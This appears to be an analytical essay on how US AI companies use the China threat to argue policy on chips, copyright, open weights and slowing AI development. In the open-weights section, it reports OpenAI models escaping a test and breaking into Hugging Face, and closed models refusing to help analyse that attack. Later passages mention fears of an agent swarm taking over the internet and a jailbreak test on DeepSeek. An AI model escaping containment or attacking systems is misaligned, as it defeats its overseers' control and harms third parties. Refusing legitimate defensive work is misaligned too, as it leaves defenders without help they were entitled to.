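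His warning about money flowing to Chinese-backed projects is weak because China lacks the chips to build many AI data centres abroad. The domestic problem he described is real, since a new American transmission line can take ten years or more. The warning about DeepSeek and data applies to users of its own app. For a company that runs a downloaded copy, hidden flaws in the model's answers are the more serious risk.

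### Would the race be over without fair use?

Fair use in American law lets people use copyrighted work without permission in some circumstances. Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers have unrestricted access to data and American companies lose fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".

His premise about China is plausible. He added that Chinese developers probably already have all the same data, so American companies would be at a new disadvantage if they lost access. But without fair use, American companies could still use work that is out of copyright and buy licences for the rest, as more than 400 Hollywood figures told the White House they should. OpenAI had already bought licences from several news publishers. Platformer called it absurd to suggest that America would immediately lose if its companies had to pay. Platformer's writer had a conflict of interest, as he co-hosts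 a podcast at The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI.

A later settlement gives a rough idea of what paying copyright owners would cost. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over about 500,000 pirated books, or about $3,000 a book. The total is about 0.2 per cent of the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026, and even a bill ten times as large would be little more than 2 per cent. But a piracy settlement isn't a licence fee, and books are easier to license than the web, which has many millions of copyright owners. No company could find and pay them all.

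Damages for past training would threaten AI companies more than the cost of future licences. American courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes, or up to $75 billion for 500,000 books. An award that large could ruin a company. Congress could prevent this by capping damages or setting a standard fee, without making all training free.

Lehane concludes that the lost data would decide the race. For that to be true, the loss would have to outweigh an American lead in compute of about nine to one. DeepSeek's founder named chips as his company's problem. Chinese laboratories also learn from American models through distillation, and those models would be worse if their developers had less data. Nobody has published an estimate of how many months the loss would set American companies back. Lehane's claim is therefore unsupported, although he had reason to fear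 expensive legal trouble. Two federal judges in California sided with Anthropic and Meta on training in June 2025, but one of them expected many other companies to lose.

### Chinese posts about American data centres

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) reported evidence that Chinese operators were trying to influence the American AI debate. It described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned.

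The first group's operators probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans on X and posted comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. The second group attacked American tariffs and technology policy, and told ChatGPT to draw cartoons that showed Trump but not Xi. The group seemed connected to accounts that falsely claimed hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data.

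Most of the posts got little or no reaction. OpenAI put the campaigns in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far such operations spread, and found "no evidence of meaningful breakout". Its investigators argued that the campaigns mattered because they revealed which messages Chinese operators were testing. That argument is fair, and OpenAI called the debate over data centres legitimate. But outsiders can't inspect the accounts, and OpenAI needs data centres that local opposition could delay.

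Others used the findings less carefully. Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America’s AI Debate*, called China an "extraordinarily influential force" in the debate and said the findings made Senator Bernie Sanders's efforts look "even more reprehensible". Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a moratorium on new data centres in March, and Sanders had held a discussion with two Chinese scholars. Near the end of the article, Rosen conceded that the campaign seemed to have had little effect. According to The Statesman's *How China-linked operators used ChatGPT to stir America’s tech debates*, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the CCP, also pointed to English-language articles in Chinese state media.

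A month before OpenAI's report, experts told Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, that it was far-fetched to think China was meaningfully driving the opposition to data centers. Samm Sacks, who studies technology in both countries, thought Chinese state media were "riding that wave" of an existing American argument. OpenAI's evidence fits this view well, because the fake accounts linked to real news stories about electricity prices, and those prices would worry American households even if no one in China mentioned them.

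### Meta's case for open models

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited Chinese rivals long before Meta had a leading AI model. Notes photographed at his Senate hearing in April 2018 suggested answering any call to break up Facebook by saying that it would strengthen Chinese companies. In October 2019 he asked a House committee not to block Libra, Facebook's planned digital currency, because China was moving quickly to launch something similar. Regulators' opposition ended Libra and China introduced a digital yuan, but the dollar is still the world's main currency.

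On 23 July 2024, two days before Altman's op-ed, Zuckerberg used China to argue for open models in an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that closing American models would mainly hurt American start-ups and universities and wouldn't keep the models from China, because spies could steal a file that fits on a thumb drive. But a spy has to get past a laboratory's security to steal each new model, while an open release gives the newest version to every Chinese company and army unit at once.

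On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA had built a military chatbot on an old version of Meta's Llama model. Meta replied that one outdated model was irrelevant when China was investing so much of its own money in AI. Three days later Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors, although the model's terms had banned military use. The announcement helped Meta answer the criticism, but the company had probably been preparing it for some time, since it named so many partners.

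In its March 2025 submission to the White House, which Platformer quotes, Meta called open models "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China". It warned that export controls on such models would let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard. It also asked Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use.

Chinese models did overtake American ones in downloads that summer, without any such controls. Meanwhile, Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). In April 2026 Meta announced a closed model, Muse Spark (Citizen Digital, *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China*). Holding back its best model conflicts with the argument that American open models are essential to beating China.

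Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, testified in the Senate on 9 April 2025 that the company's executives had begun briefing Chinese officials on AI and other technologies in 2015, hoping to enter the Chinese market. She linked these briefings directly to the Chinese military's use of Llama, Meta's AI model. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality" and said that Zuckerberg's interest in China had been public for years and that it doesn't operate its services there.

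The link to Llama is the weakest part of her account, because anyone could get the model years later without a briefing. Her broader point about Meta's interests is harder to dismiss. Meta doesn't offer Facebook in China, but it reported more than $18 billion in 2024 revenue from advertisers based there, about a tenth of its total. Meta can still be right about open models, but with that much Chinese revenue it isn't simply China's opponent.

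### Nvidia's case for selling chips to China

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that the way to beat China is to sell to it. At a trade fair in Taipei in May 2025, he called export controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 in four years. In November he told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race. Within hours he said in a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind" America, which had to win over developers worldwide.

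Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving those programs to another company's chips takes work. Huang says that half of the world's AI developers are in China. He argues that if they keep using CUDA, their models will run best on American chips wherever people download them. If they can't buy Nvidia's chips, they would write for Huawei's instead. Huawei's platform would improve as more people used it, and China would eventually export the chips and models together. Nvidia would also lose revenue that pays for its research.

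Some evidence supports Huang's argument. Chinese-made chips have taken a large share of China's market since the export controls began in 2022, and DeepSeek's models already run on them. But his argument depends on Beijing being willing to rely on American chips if Washington allowed their sale. China had been trying to build a complete chip industry by 2030 since long before the controls. In the summer of 2025, Washington again allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a weakened chip designed for that market, but Chinese officials soon discouraged companies from buying it.

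Selling chips also gives Chinese laboratories more computing power, which is what they lack most. A Chinese developer can use an Nvidia chip for years to train models that compete with American ones, even if Washington later stops sales. China would benefit from the extra computing power immediately, but most of the benefit to the United States from the dependence that Huang describes would come over a decade or more. Like Ding's doubts about chip controls, the case for sales is therefore strongest if AI transforms national power slowly, though Nvidia earns money from the sales either way.

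### Google, Microsoft and investors

The other large companies also argued that competition with China required changes they would profit from. In March 2025 Google asked for a federal law overriding state AI laws and for protection from liability when customers misuse its models. Meyer reports that Google opposed Biden's limits on chip exports to third countries, saying they burdened American cloud companies. Also according to Meyer, it wanted a review of AI patents "granted in error", especially because Chinese companies were getting a growing number of American AI patents.

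Microsoft wanted to keep the part of those limits that confined the best chips to data centres certified by the American government. This would stop Chinese companies from renting chips through small operators that ask few questions, and would also send customers to large operators such as Microsoft. Renting abroad later became one of the main ways for Chinese laboratories to get compute, as Microsoft had warned.

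The investor Marc Andreessen has been unusually open about how bringing up China can sway policymakers. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* cites his account of meetings in Washington, where policymakers who favoured regulating AI began to talk about helping American companies win once he mentioned China. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups that regulation might burden.

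### The dispute over open weights in July 2026

These companies had mostly used China against regulators and courts. In the summer of 2026 they used it against each other.

The government had considered acting against Chinese models the year before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) lists several plans, including one to put Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence, and one at the White House to make American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Officials who feared harming innovation blocked these plans, but some of them had left by the time Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Restrictions were under discussion again within days.

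The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, though rivals, were both lobbying for government reviews that would also cover weaker competitors such as Meta, and for more attention to the dangers of Chinese open models. An OpenAI executive spoke of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese technology, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026). On 19 July David Sacks, a venture investor who advises the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition".

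The administration took up part of the warning. Its science adviser, Kratsios, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through covert distillation, but defended open models in general. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for such theft, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports.

Start-ups were the first to organise against a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Almost 200 companies appealed to Trump and other officials through the newly formed Little Tech Association, according to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*. One member, Suhail Doshi, told The Next Web that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" and that a ban would be "great for Anthropic". The first claim is probably exaggerated, since start-ups could switch to American open models or pay more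 for closed ones, but many of them choose Chinese models to save money.

Larger companies followed on 24 July with a public letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, IBM and Andreessen Horowitz. They wrote that America wins by spreading AI through factories, hospitals and farms, that open models keep prices down, and that defenders against hacking need models as good as the attackers'. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and deal with unlawful distillation through narrower laws. Huang shared the letter in his first post on X.

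Shepard (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the signatories never mentioned China. They wrote about American leadership, but the models officials were considering restricting were Chinese. Ding's theory supplies the missing argument. If a Chinese model makes an American factory more productive, American power grows much as it would with an American model, unless Beijing can later withhold better versions.

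OpenAI and Google signed the letter over the weekend, although both mostly sell closed models. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), including Amazon, SpaceX, the Chinese computer maker Lenovo, and DoorDash, which runs Chinese models. Signing committed OpenAI to little, because the letter allowed for action against distillation, which OpenAI wanted, and left open whether Americans should be free to use Kimi K3.

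OpenAI has had mixed motives for openness before. In an October 2022 email that Willison (2026) reproduces, Altman told OpenAI's board that releasing a small free model would discourage others from releasing their own and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Free Chinese models can have the same effect on OpenAI. The company released its own open model in 2025 partly in response to China, and Fortune's *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025) suggested that the decision put American AI in the rare position of following instead of leading.

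### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic didn't sign. Amodei published his reasons in a post for Anthropic on 27 July and wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build models more powerful than any American ones and use them for permanent military superiority or repression. He argued that open weights are irrelevant to that fear, because the most dangerous model might be one that a laboratory trained in secret and gave only to the PLA. His second fear was that criminals would use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks. Banning American businesses from using open models wouldn't stop criminals either.

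He asked for tighter chip controls, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. For example, he said, someone might make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence could take years.

Both sides had evidence on hacking. That month, OpenAI models had escaped from a test and broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, closed commercial models refused to help on security grounds, so it used open ones that it could run itself. This supports the signatories. But Firefox's developers found many bugs with Mythos Preview, a closed model, so defenders don't need open weights if the model's developer gives them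 access. Neither case is evidence about biological viruses, where Amodei's argument is stronger.

Amodei's testing proposal has a problem that he partly acknowledged. If a Chinese model failed the American test, a criminal could still download it from elsewhere, which is also his objection to a ban. Amodei therefore wrote that testing would have to be global and include China. Sacks instead argued in August that a testing agency would "handicap the U.S. relative to China" because China wouldn't adopt the same constraints (both quoted in Fortune, 2026). Chinese laboratories were publishing more safety tests by the end of the year, but nothing required them to meet an American standard.

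### Did OpenAI and Anthropic want a ban?

There is little public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic explicitly asked for a ban. Axios quotes one anonymous source, who said that leading laboratories "or their allies" had brought the administration ideas for banning open models every three to five months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he himself had taken part in no such conversation, and Amodei's denial covers all of Anthropic. There is better evidence that both companies lobbied for restrictions on Chinese models. The Information and The New York Times both reported their warnings. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises the Times account.

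In practice, the two requests could have had the same result. If the government had put Moonshot on the Entity List for distilling Fable, American companies would have lost access to Kimi K3 almost as surely as under a ban. Amodei asked for "policy interventions" to deter distillation but didn't say which ones, so he could truthfully oppose a ban on open models while supporting a policy that could, depending on the penalty, remove the best of them from the American market.

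Everyone in the dispute had money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and free competitors threaten their prices. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) adds that open models could give Nvidia new customers as the big laboratories design their own chips. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power. Commercial interest explains well who signed early, but it is a weaker explanation for Amodei's request for mandatory tests, which would also apply to Anthropic's models. Still, a rich company can afford such tests more easily than a start-up can.

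The signatories got what they wanted at first. According to The New York Times, senior officials had discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and barring American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese developers, but then backed off. In early August the White House finished its voluntary framework for reviewing new models, which excluded open models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan said the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Action against particular Chinese companies remained possible.

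Zuckerberg returned to the argument on 10 August, when Meta released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer. He opposed restricting foreign open models and asked the government to remove "hurdles" for American ones, as Fortune (2026) reports. Even Senator Tom Cotton, who wanted to stop all federal contractors from using Chinese models, recommended building an American open alternative.

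## How Anthropic has argued from the China threat

On 6 January 2025, two weeks before DeepSeek's R1 model made the company widely known in the US, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for tighter chip controls in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025). He wrote it with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They expected AI to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering by 2027. Much of Anthropic's later argument about China rests on similar forecasts, because they make the next few years matter more than the decades after them.

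### From DeepSeek to Davos

R1 seemed to weaken the case for controls, since a Chinese laboratory had come close to the frontier on a small budget. About a week later, Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's costs were roughly what anyone should have expected. The cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling about fourfold a year, and he reckoned that the cost should halve again because DeepSeek's base model was somewhat weaker than its American rivals. A model costing an eighth as much as American ones from a year earlier was therefore on trend.

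He added that falling costs don't reduce the need for chips, because developers spend the savings on training better models. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China got that many chips, the world would be "bipolar", and China might take a commanding lead by putting more people and money into military uses of AI. If it didn't, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, and they might use it to build better AI and make their lead last.

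Amodei thought only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting those millions of chips. Smugglers might hide $1 billion worth, he wrote, but would struggle to hide even $10 billion. The 2026 estimate of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands is $10 billion, so he may have underrated the smugglers. But his figures for DeepSeek imply a price of $20,000 a chip, and at that price $10 billion buys half a million chips, well short of millions.

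In February 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk why someone worried about AI safety would want the United States to stay ahead. Opponents of AI regulation kept arguing that slowing down would let China overtake the United States, and he called that argument "absolutely correct". He argued that if the two countries were level, neither could take time for safety without falling behind. If the United States led by two years, it could spend six months making its AI safe and still be 18 months ahead. He conceded that this plan might be futile. The US lead averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025, and spending six months on safety would reduce a lead of that size to one month.

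Amodei accepted part of Nvidia's argument. He said Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but that this was "almost irrelevant" because the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest. He was also less worried about Chinese companies renting chips abroad than about them buying chips, because a government can cut off access to rented chips at once. By May 2026, Anthropic's first request included stopping Chinese companies from renting chips abroad.

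Anthropic already barred users in China and other restricted regions. In September 2025 it also stopped serving companies elsewhere whose majority owners are based in those regions. That December, Anthropic's head of national security told senators that no other frontier developer had gone so far (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*).

Chhabra conceded that China had large advantages. In 2024 it added over ten times as much electricity generating capacity as the United States, and it can build more than 200 times as many ships. He called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could catch up. Control matters because Washington can refuse an export licence much faster than it can build shipyards. He therefore opposed selling China the H200, an Nvidia chip close in performance to the newest ones.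 His account of Chinese motives is weaker. He said the CCP wants "run-the-table dominance" and cited Xi's study session of April 2025, but specialists disagreed about what that session meant.

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026). The comparison fits insofar as a seller can't take chips back and the buyer can use them to train one model after another. But China already has nuclear weapons. Chips also have many civilian uses, and unlike a nuclear weapon, which is dangerous on delivery, they add to military power only after someone trains a model and an army learns to use it.

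### The two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic gave its fullest version of the argument in *2028*, which it published on 14 May 2026. Anthropic avoids calling the competition a race, because a race has a finish line, and describes four fronts:

1. Intelligence: who builds the most capable models.
2. Domestic adoption: who puts AI to best use in business and government.
3. Global distribution: who supplies the AI that the world economy runs on.
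4. Resilience: who stays politically stable while AI changes the economy.

Anthropic puts intelligence first because it expects new model abilities to change the balance of power most, and because it thinks better models also win users at home and abroad. The second reason is only partly right. By late 2026 closed models took most of the money, but Chinese models processed most of the tokens on OpenRouter despite being months behind.

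Anthropic also expects a lead in compute to compound through recursive self-improvement. It thinks the United States, if it acts quickly, may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

That would be a big change from the lead of "at least several months" that the paper gives for May 2026. Parrack's estimate of research speeds implies that American laboratories would gain almost six months a year, so if the lead was seven months in May 2026, it would reach about a year and a half by mid-2028. But this calculation leaves out copying, so it applies only if controls and the crackdown on distillation work very well. In November 2026, Ahmed considered both measures and estimated that the gap would grow to nine months at most.

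In Anthropic's first scenario, Washington has closed the loopholes and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. An American laboratory makes a leap in 2028 like the one to Mythos Preview, and China does not match it until 2029 or 2030. American AI runs much of the world economy, while Chinese companies sell only to a small group of autocracies. Democracies use the time to set rules for AI, repair their cyber defences and bargain with Beijing from a strong position. Anthropic expects such a lead to deter aggression, but Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, warns that Beijing might move against Taiwan or American AI companies before the lead becomes permanent.

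In the second scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces. PLA hackers get into more infrastructure in most of the world. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries, running cheap models that are good enough. China can spare its own older chips for them because it uses American chips at home.

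Anthropic's announcement of the paper describes China as "even overtaking America" in this second world. In the paper's scenario, Chinese models stay a few months behind, about where they were when the paper came out. Anthropic is therefore warning against roughly the same gap continuing until 2028, when it expects models to be far more powerful.

The paper ends with three requests. Anthropic wants Washington to close the loopholes by spending more on enforcement and tightening limits on smuggled chips, foreign data centres and chipmaking tools. It wants the government to deter distillation, for example by clearly outlawing it and helping American laboratories share information about attacks. It also wants the Trump administration to keep promoting American AI abroad.

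### Ding's seven objections

Writing in ChinAI about two weeks later, Ding compared the paper to religious dogma and questioned seven of its assumptions. The replies below come from Anthropic's other statements and other evidence, and were not written in response to Ding.

| Anthropic's claim | Ding's objection | Reply or other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI will have arrived by 2028, so there is little time to act | Amodei earlier said 2026 or 2027, and the date is always two years away | In 2025 Anthropic also gave 2030 as an outer limit |
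| Armies can field new AI abilities in weeks | General-purpose technologies take decades to change armies | Weeks is realistic for hacking software, but not for new ways of fighting |
| If models are nearly equal, China could gain the advantage through adoption | Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate | China has a much larger industrial base |
| Either democracies or authoritarian governments will shape AI | More than two futures are possible, and the two countries' AI is already mixed together | Anthropic calls its scenarios hypothetical |
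| If China had built a Mythos first, the CCP would have had first access | Chinese rules on reporting software flaws are unclear | Ding accepts that the claim has some validity |
| Chinese laboratories rely on large-scale distillation | Broad action against it could hurt American developers, and Anthropic itself paid $1.5 billion over pirated books | American security agencies have made similar accusations |
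| A close race makes developers less careful | A large American lead isn't necessarily safer, and chip controls make cooperation harder | A standard race model partly supports each side |

Ding is right that the forecast has slipped. In January 2025 Amodei thought 2026 or 2027 most likely. In June 2026 he thought another year or two of progress would probably be enough. The middle of his range therefore moved from the end of 2026 to the end of 2027, about a year's slip in 17 months. If the forecast kept slipping at that rate, it would come true around 2031, although two forecasts are very little evidence for a trend.

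Anthropic did allow for some delay, saying in its February 2025 statement on the Paris AI summit that such systems would arrive possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030" (Anthropic). A reader of Ding's newsletter also complained that Ding dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement, apart from one sentence. That complaint looked stronger by September, when Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping build its successors.

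A more serious weakness is that Anthropic describes only two of four possible scenarios. Washington can tighten its policies or not, and Chinese models can fall far behind or stay close. Anthropic includes only the two combinations in which American policy decides the outcome. It leaves out a world in which Washington does everything Anthropic asks and Chinese laboratories stay close anyway, through better algorithms and their own chips. It also leaves out one in which Washington does nothing new and Chinese laboratories fall behind for lack of money or compute. The November 2026 rule on rented chips moved the United States closer to the scenarios with tighter policies, and the models released in 2027 should help to show whether Chinese laboratories are falling far behind or staying close.

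Ding also objects to treating American and Chinese AI as separate systems. Perplexity, an American start-up, lets subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and once offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 further trained to remove censorship. This makes an all-American or all-Chinese future less likely, although the two countries could still have very different amounts of compute.

On distillation, Ding's remark about pirated books is a fair charge of inconsistency, but it isn't evidence of how much Chinese laboratories copy. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of Claude and GPT models, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation.

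The argument about safety is more evenly balanced. Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety results by 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model obeyed 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese developers were less careful, but not that a close race was the cause.

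Ding replies by citing *Racing to the Precipice*, which found that adding teams to a race can sometimes make it safer. But Anthropic's claim concerns the size of the lead, not the number of teams. In that model, a leader that knows the size of its lead is more careful when the lead is big, as Anthropic expects. It is less careful when enmity between teams is high, which fits Ding's point that chip controls have a downside. Ding adds that the controls could make it harder to agree on using the chips themselves to verify a deal.

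### Can the controls be succeeding and failing at once?

In the same announcement, Anthropic calls the export controls "incredibly successful" and warns that China could catch up within two years. It says the controls have given the United States a large and growing lead in compute, but Chinese laboratories keep their models close to American ones through loopholes and distillation. The two claims are consistent, because the controls can limit China's chips without keeping its models far behind.

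However, Anthropic's explanation for why Chinese models stay close has changed. In January 2025 Amodei took no position on distillation. He attributed DeepSeek's success to talented engineers and a reported 50,000 chips, perhaps a third to a half of what a major American company had. He thought export controls hadn't yet held DeepSeek back much, but he expected the gap in chips to grow greatly with the next generation. Parrack estimated in 2026 that a leading American laboratory had 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. If the two estimates are comparable, the gap probably grew, but by less than Amodei expected.

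A harder problem is that Anthropic's argument fits any result. Anthropic can credit the controls if Chinese models fall behind and blame loopholes if they keep up. Closing a loophole and seeing whether the gap widens would test the argument. The rule on rented chips and better defences against distillation are both such tests. The delay to Z.ai's model is an early sign in Anthropic's favour, but a single delay could have many causes.

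### Slowing down while staying ahead

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking tools with one another and deny them to adversaries. Less democratic countries could join later if they met its standards, which would include rejecting AI-powered repression. He called two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step towards tighter export controls. The Decoder described the essay as "Cold War logic in AI clothing". But Amodei also wanted limits on democratic governments' use of AI, including a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home.

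He wrote that a country three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The two armies are roughly 500 years apart, so military technology would have to advance about 170 times faster than it did over those centuries for three years to make that much difference. Even Aschenbrenner's forecast is closer to ten times the usual pace.

By September Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI was playing a growing part in building its successors, and OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. In 2025 he had told people who wanted a pause to first find compelling evidence of danger, and he now thought there was enough evidence to act.

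His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, so that others can check whether the company keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify them.

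The second step depends on the American lead. As Bauschard summarises the essay, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the CCP. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic had asked Washington in May to secure a lead of the same length, 12 to 24 months, so in principle the controls would create the lead that pacing uses up.

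People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei expected the controls and other measures to widen the lead significantly over three to five years. But he expected AI agents to become very dangerous well before then, within 6 to 12 months. At first, then, any time the United States spent on caution would have to come out of the lead it already had, which was months, not years.

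Anthropic's own account of distillation suggests that this limit is too strict, because laboratories that depend on copying American models would slow down too. The limit makes sense if most Chinese progress is home-grown, but then a crackdown on distillation wouldn't widen the lead much.

Bauschard accuses Amodei of being inconsistent in a different way, by warning that AI might escape human control when he writes about safety but treating it as obedient to the state when he writes about China. This is unfair to the passage that Bauschard quotes, in which Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI, and that if they avoided this, they could dominate democracies militarily.

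The third step needs China's help, while the other measures are meant to hold China back. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked in ABC News what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricted China's compute. Anthropic argued in the May paper that talks go best when the United States has a large lead. A weaker country may have more reason to bargain, but it also has reason to suspect that any limit on AI would make its weakness permanent. Amodei's follow-up essay concentrated on what Americans could do alone and proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

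### What the requests would cost Anthropic

Critics in the United States and China say that Anthropic uses the threat from China to protect its business. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire in May 2026 called export controls a "rhetorical cudgel" for regulation that would entrench the company. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Chinese state media that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models. Who would bear the costs varies a good deal among the company's positions.

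| Position | Effect on Anthropic | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing Chinese-owned customers | Loses sales | Rivals can take the customers |
| Tighter chip controls | Little direct cost, as it doesn't sell chips | Nvidia loses sales and Chinese developers lose compute |
| Action against distillation | Protects its models | Chinese developers lose a cheap way to improve |
| Promoting American AI abroad | Gains customers | Other American developers gain too, while Chinese ones lose |
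| Mandatory safety tests | Adds expense and could block a release | Smaller developers find the expense harder to bear |
| Coordinated pacing | Delays its new models | Rivals have less chance to overtake it |

Anthropic's clearest sacrifice is refusing Chinese-owned customers, although this also makes distillation harder. The three requests in the May paper would barely burden Anthropic, and two of them would directly hurt its Chinese competitors. None would regulate American developers, so The Daily Wire's charge better fits the June essay, in which Amodei asked for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. That power could stop Anthropic's own releases. Chhabra also made a commercial request in his testimony, urging the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to use models from all the American frontier laboratories.

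Amodei said at Davos that Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese competitor. If that is true, it suggests that Anthropic had little to gain at the time from weakening Chinese competitors. But he said it six months before Kimi K3 came out, and any chief executive would want investors to believe it. The January 2025 op-ed is better evidence of conviction, because Chinese models were then a much smaller threat to Anthropic's sales.

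How a slowdown would affect Anthropic's business depends on which companies take part. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race when it proposed a slowdown, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors about a $30 trillion market. Anthropic would probably stay ahead if all the leading companies slowed down equally, but it would risk losing customers and its lead if it slowed down alone.

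## Lobbying records, opinion polls and what the argument has changed in policy

Amodei's pacing plan would slow his own company as well as its rivals. Most of what AI companies request in the name of competition with China would burden them much less. The table compares five companies. A dash means a company's public position is unclear.

| Company | Chip exports | Open weights | State laws | Copyright | Pacing |
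|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Strict for China, looser elsewhere | Warned about Chinese models, but signed the letter defending open ones | Wanted federal exemptions in 2025, backed an Illinois safety bill in 2026 | Training is fair use | Proposed global governance that could include China |
| Meta | — | No restrictions, though it keeps its own best model closed | Federal law should override them | Training is fair use | — |
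| Google | Fewer limits on sales outside China | Signed the letter | Federal law should override them | Exceptions for training | — |
| Nvidia | Sell to China | No "premature restrictions" | One federal standard | — | — |
| Anthropic | Stricter, including for rented chips | No ban, but mandatory tests for powerful models | Opposed a federal override in 2025 | Defended fair use in court | Slow down together, within the American lead |

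The companies disagree most where they sell different things. Nvidia wants to sell China chips that OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to models, want to keep from it. If the Chinese threat alone decided the companies' positions, they would mostly agree, since they all face it.

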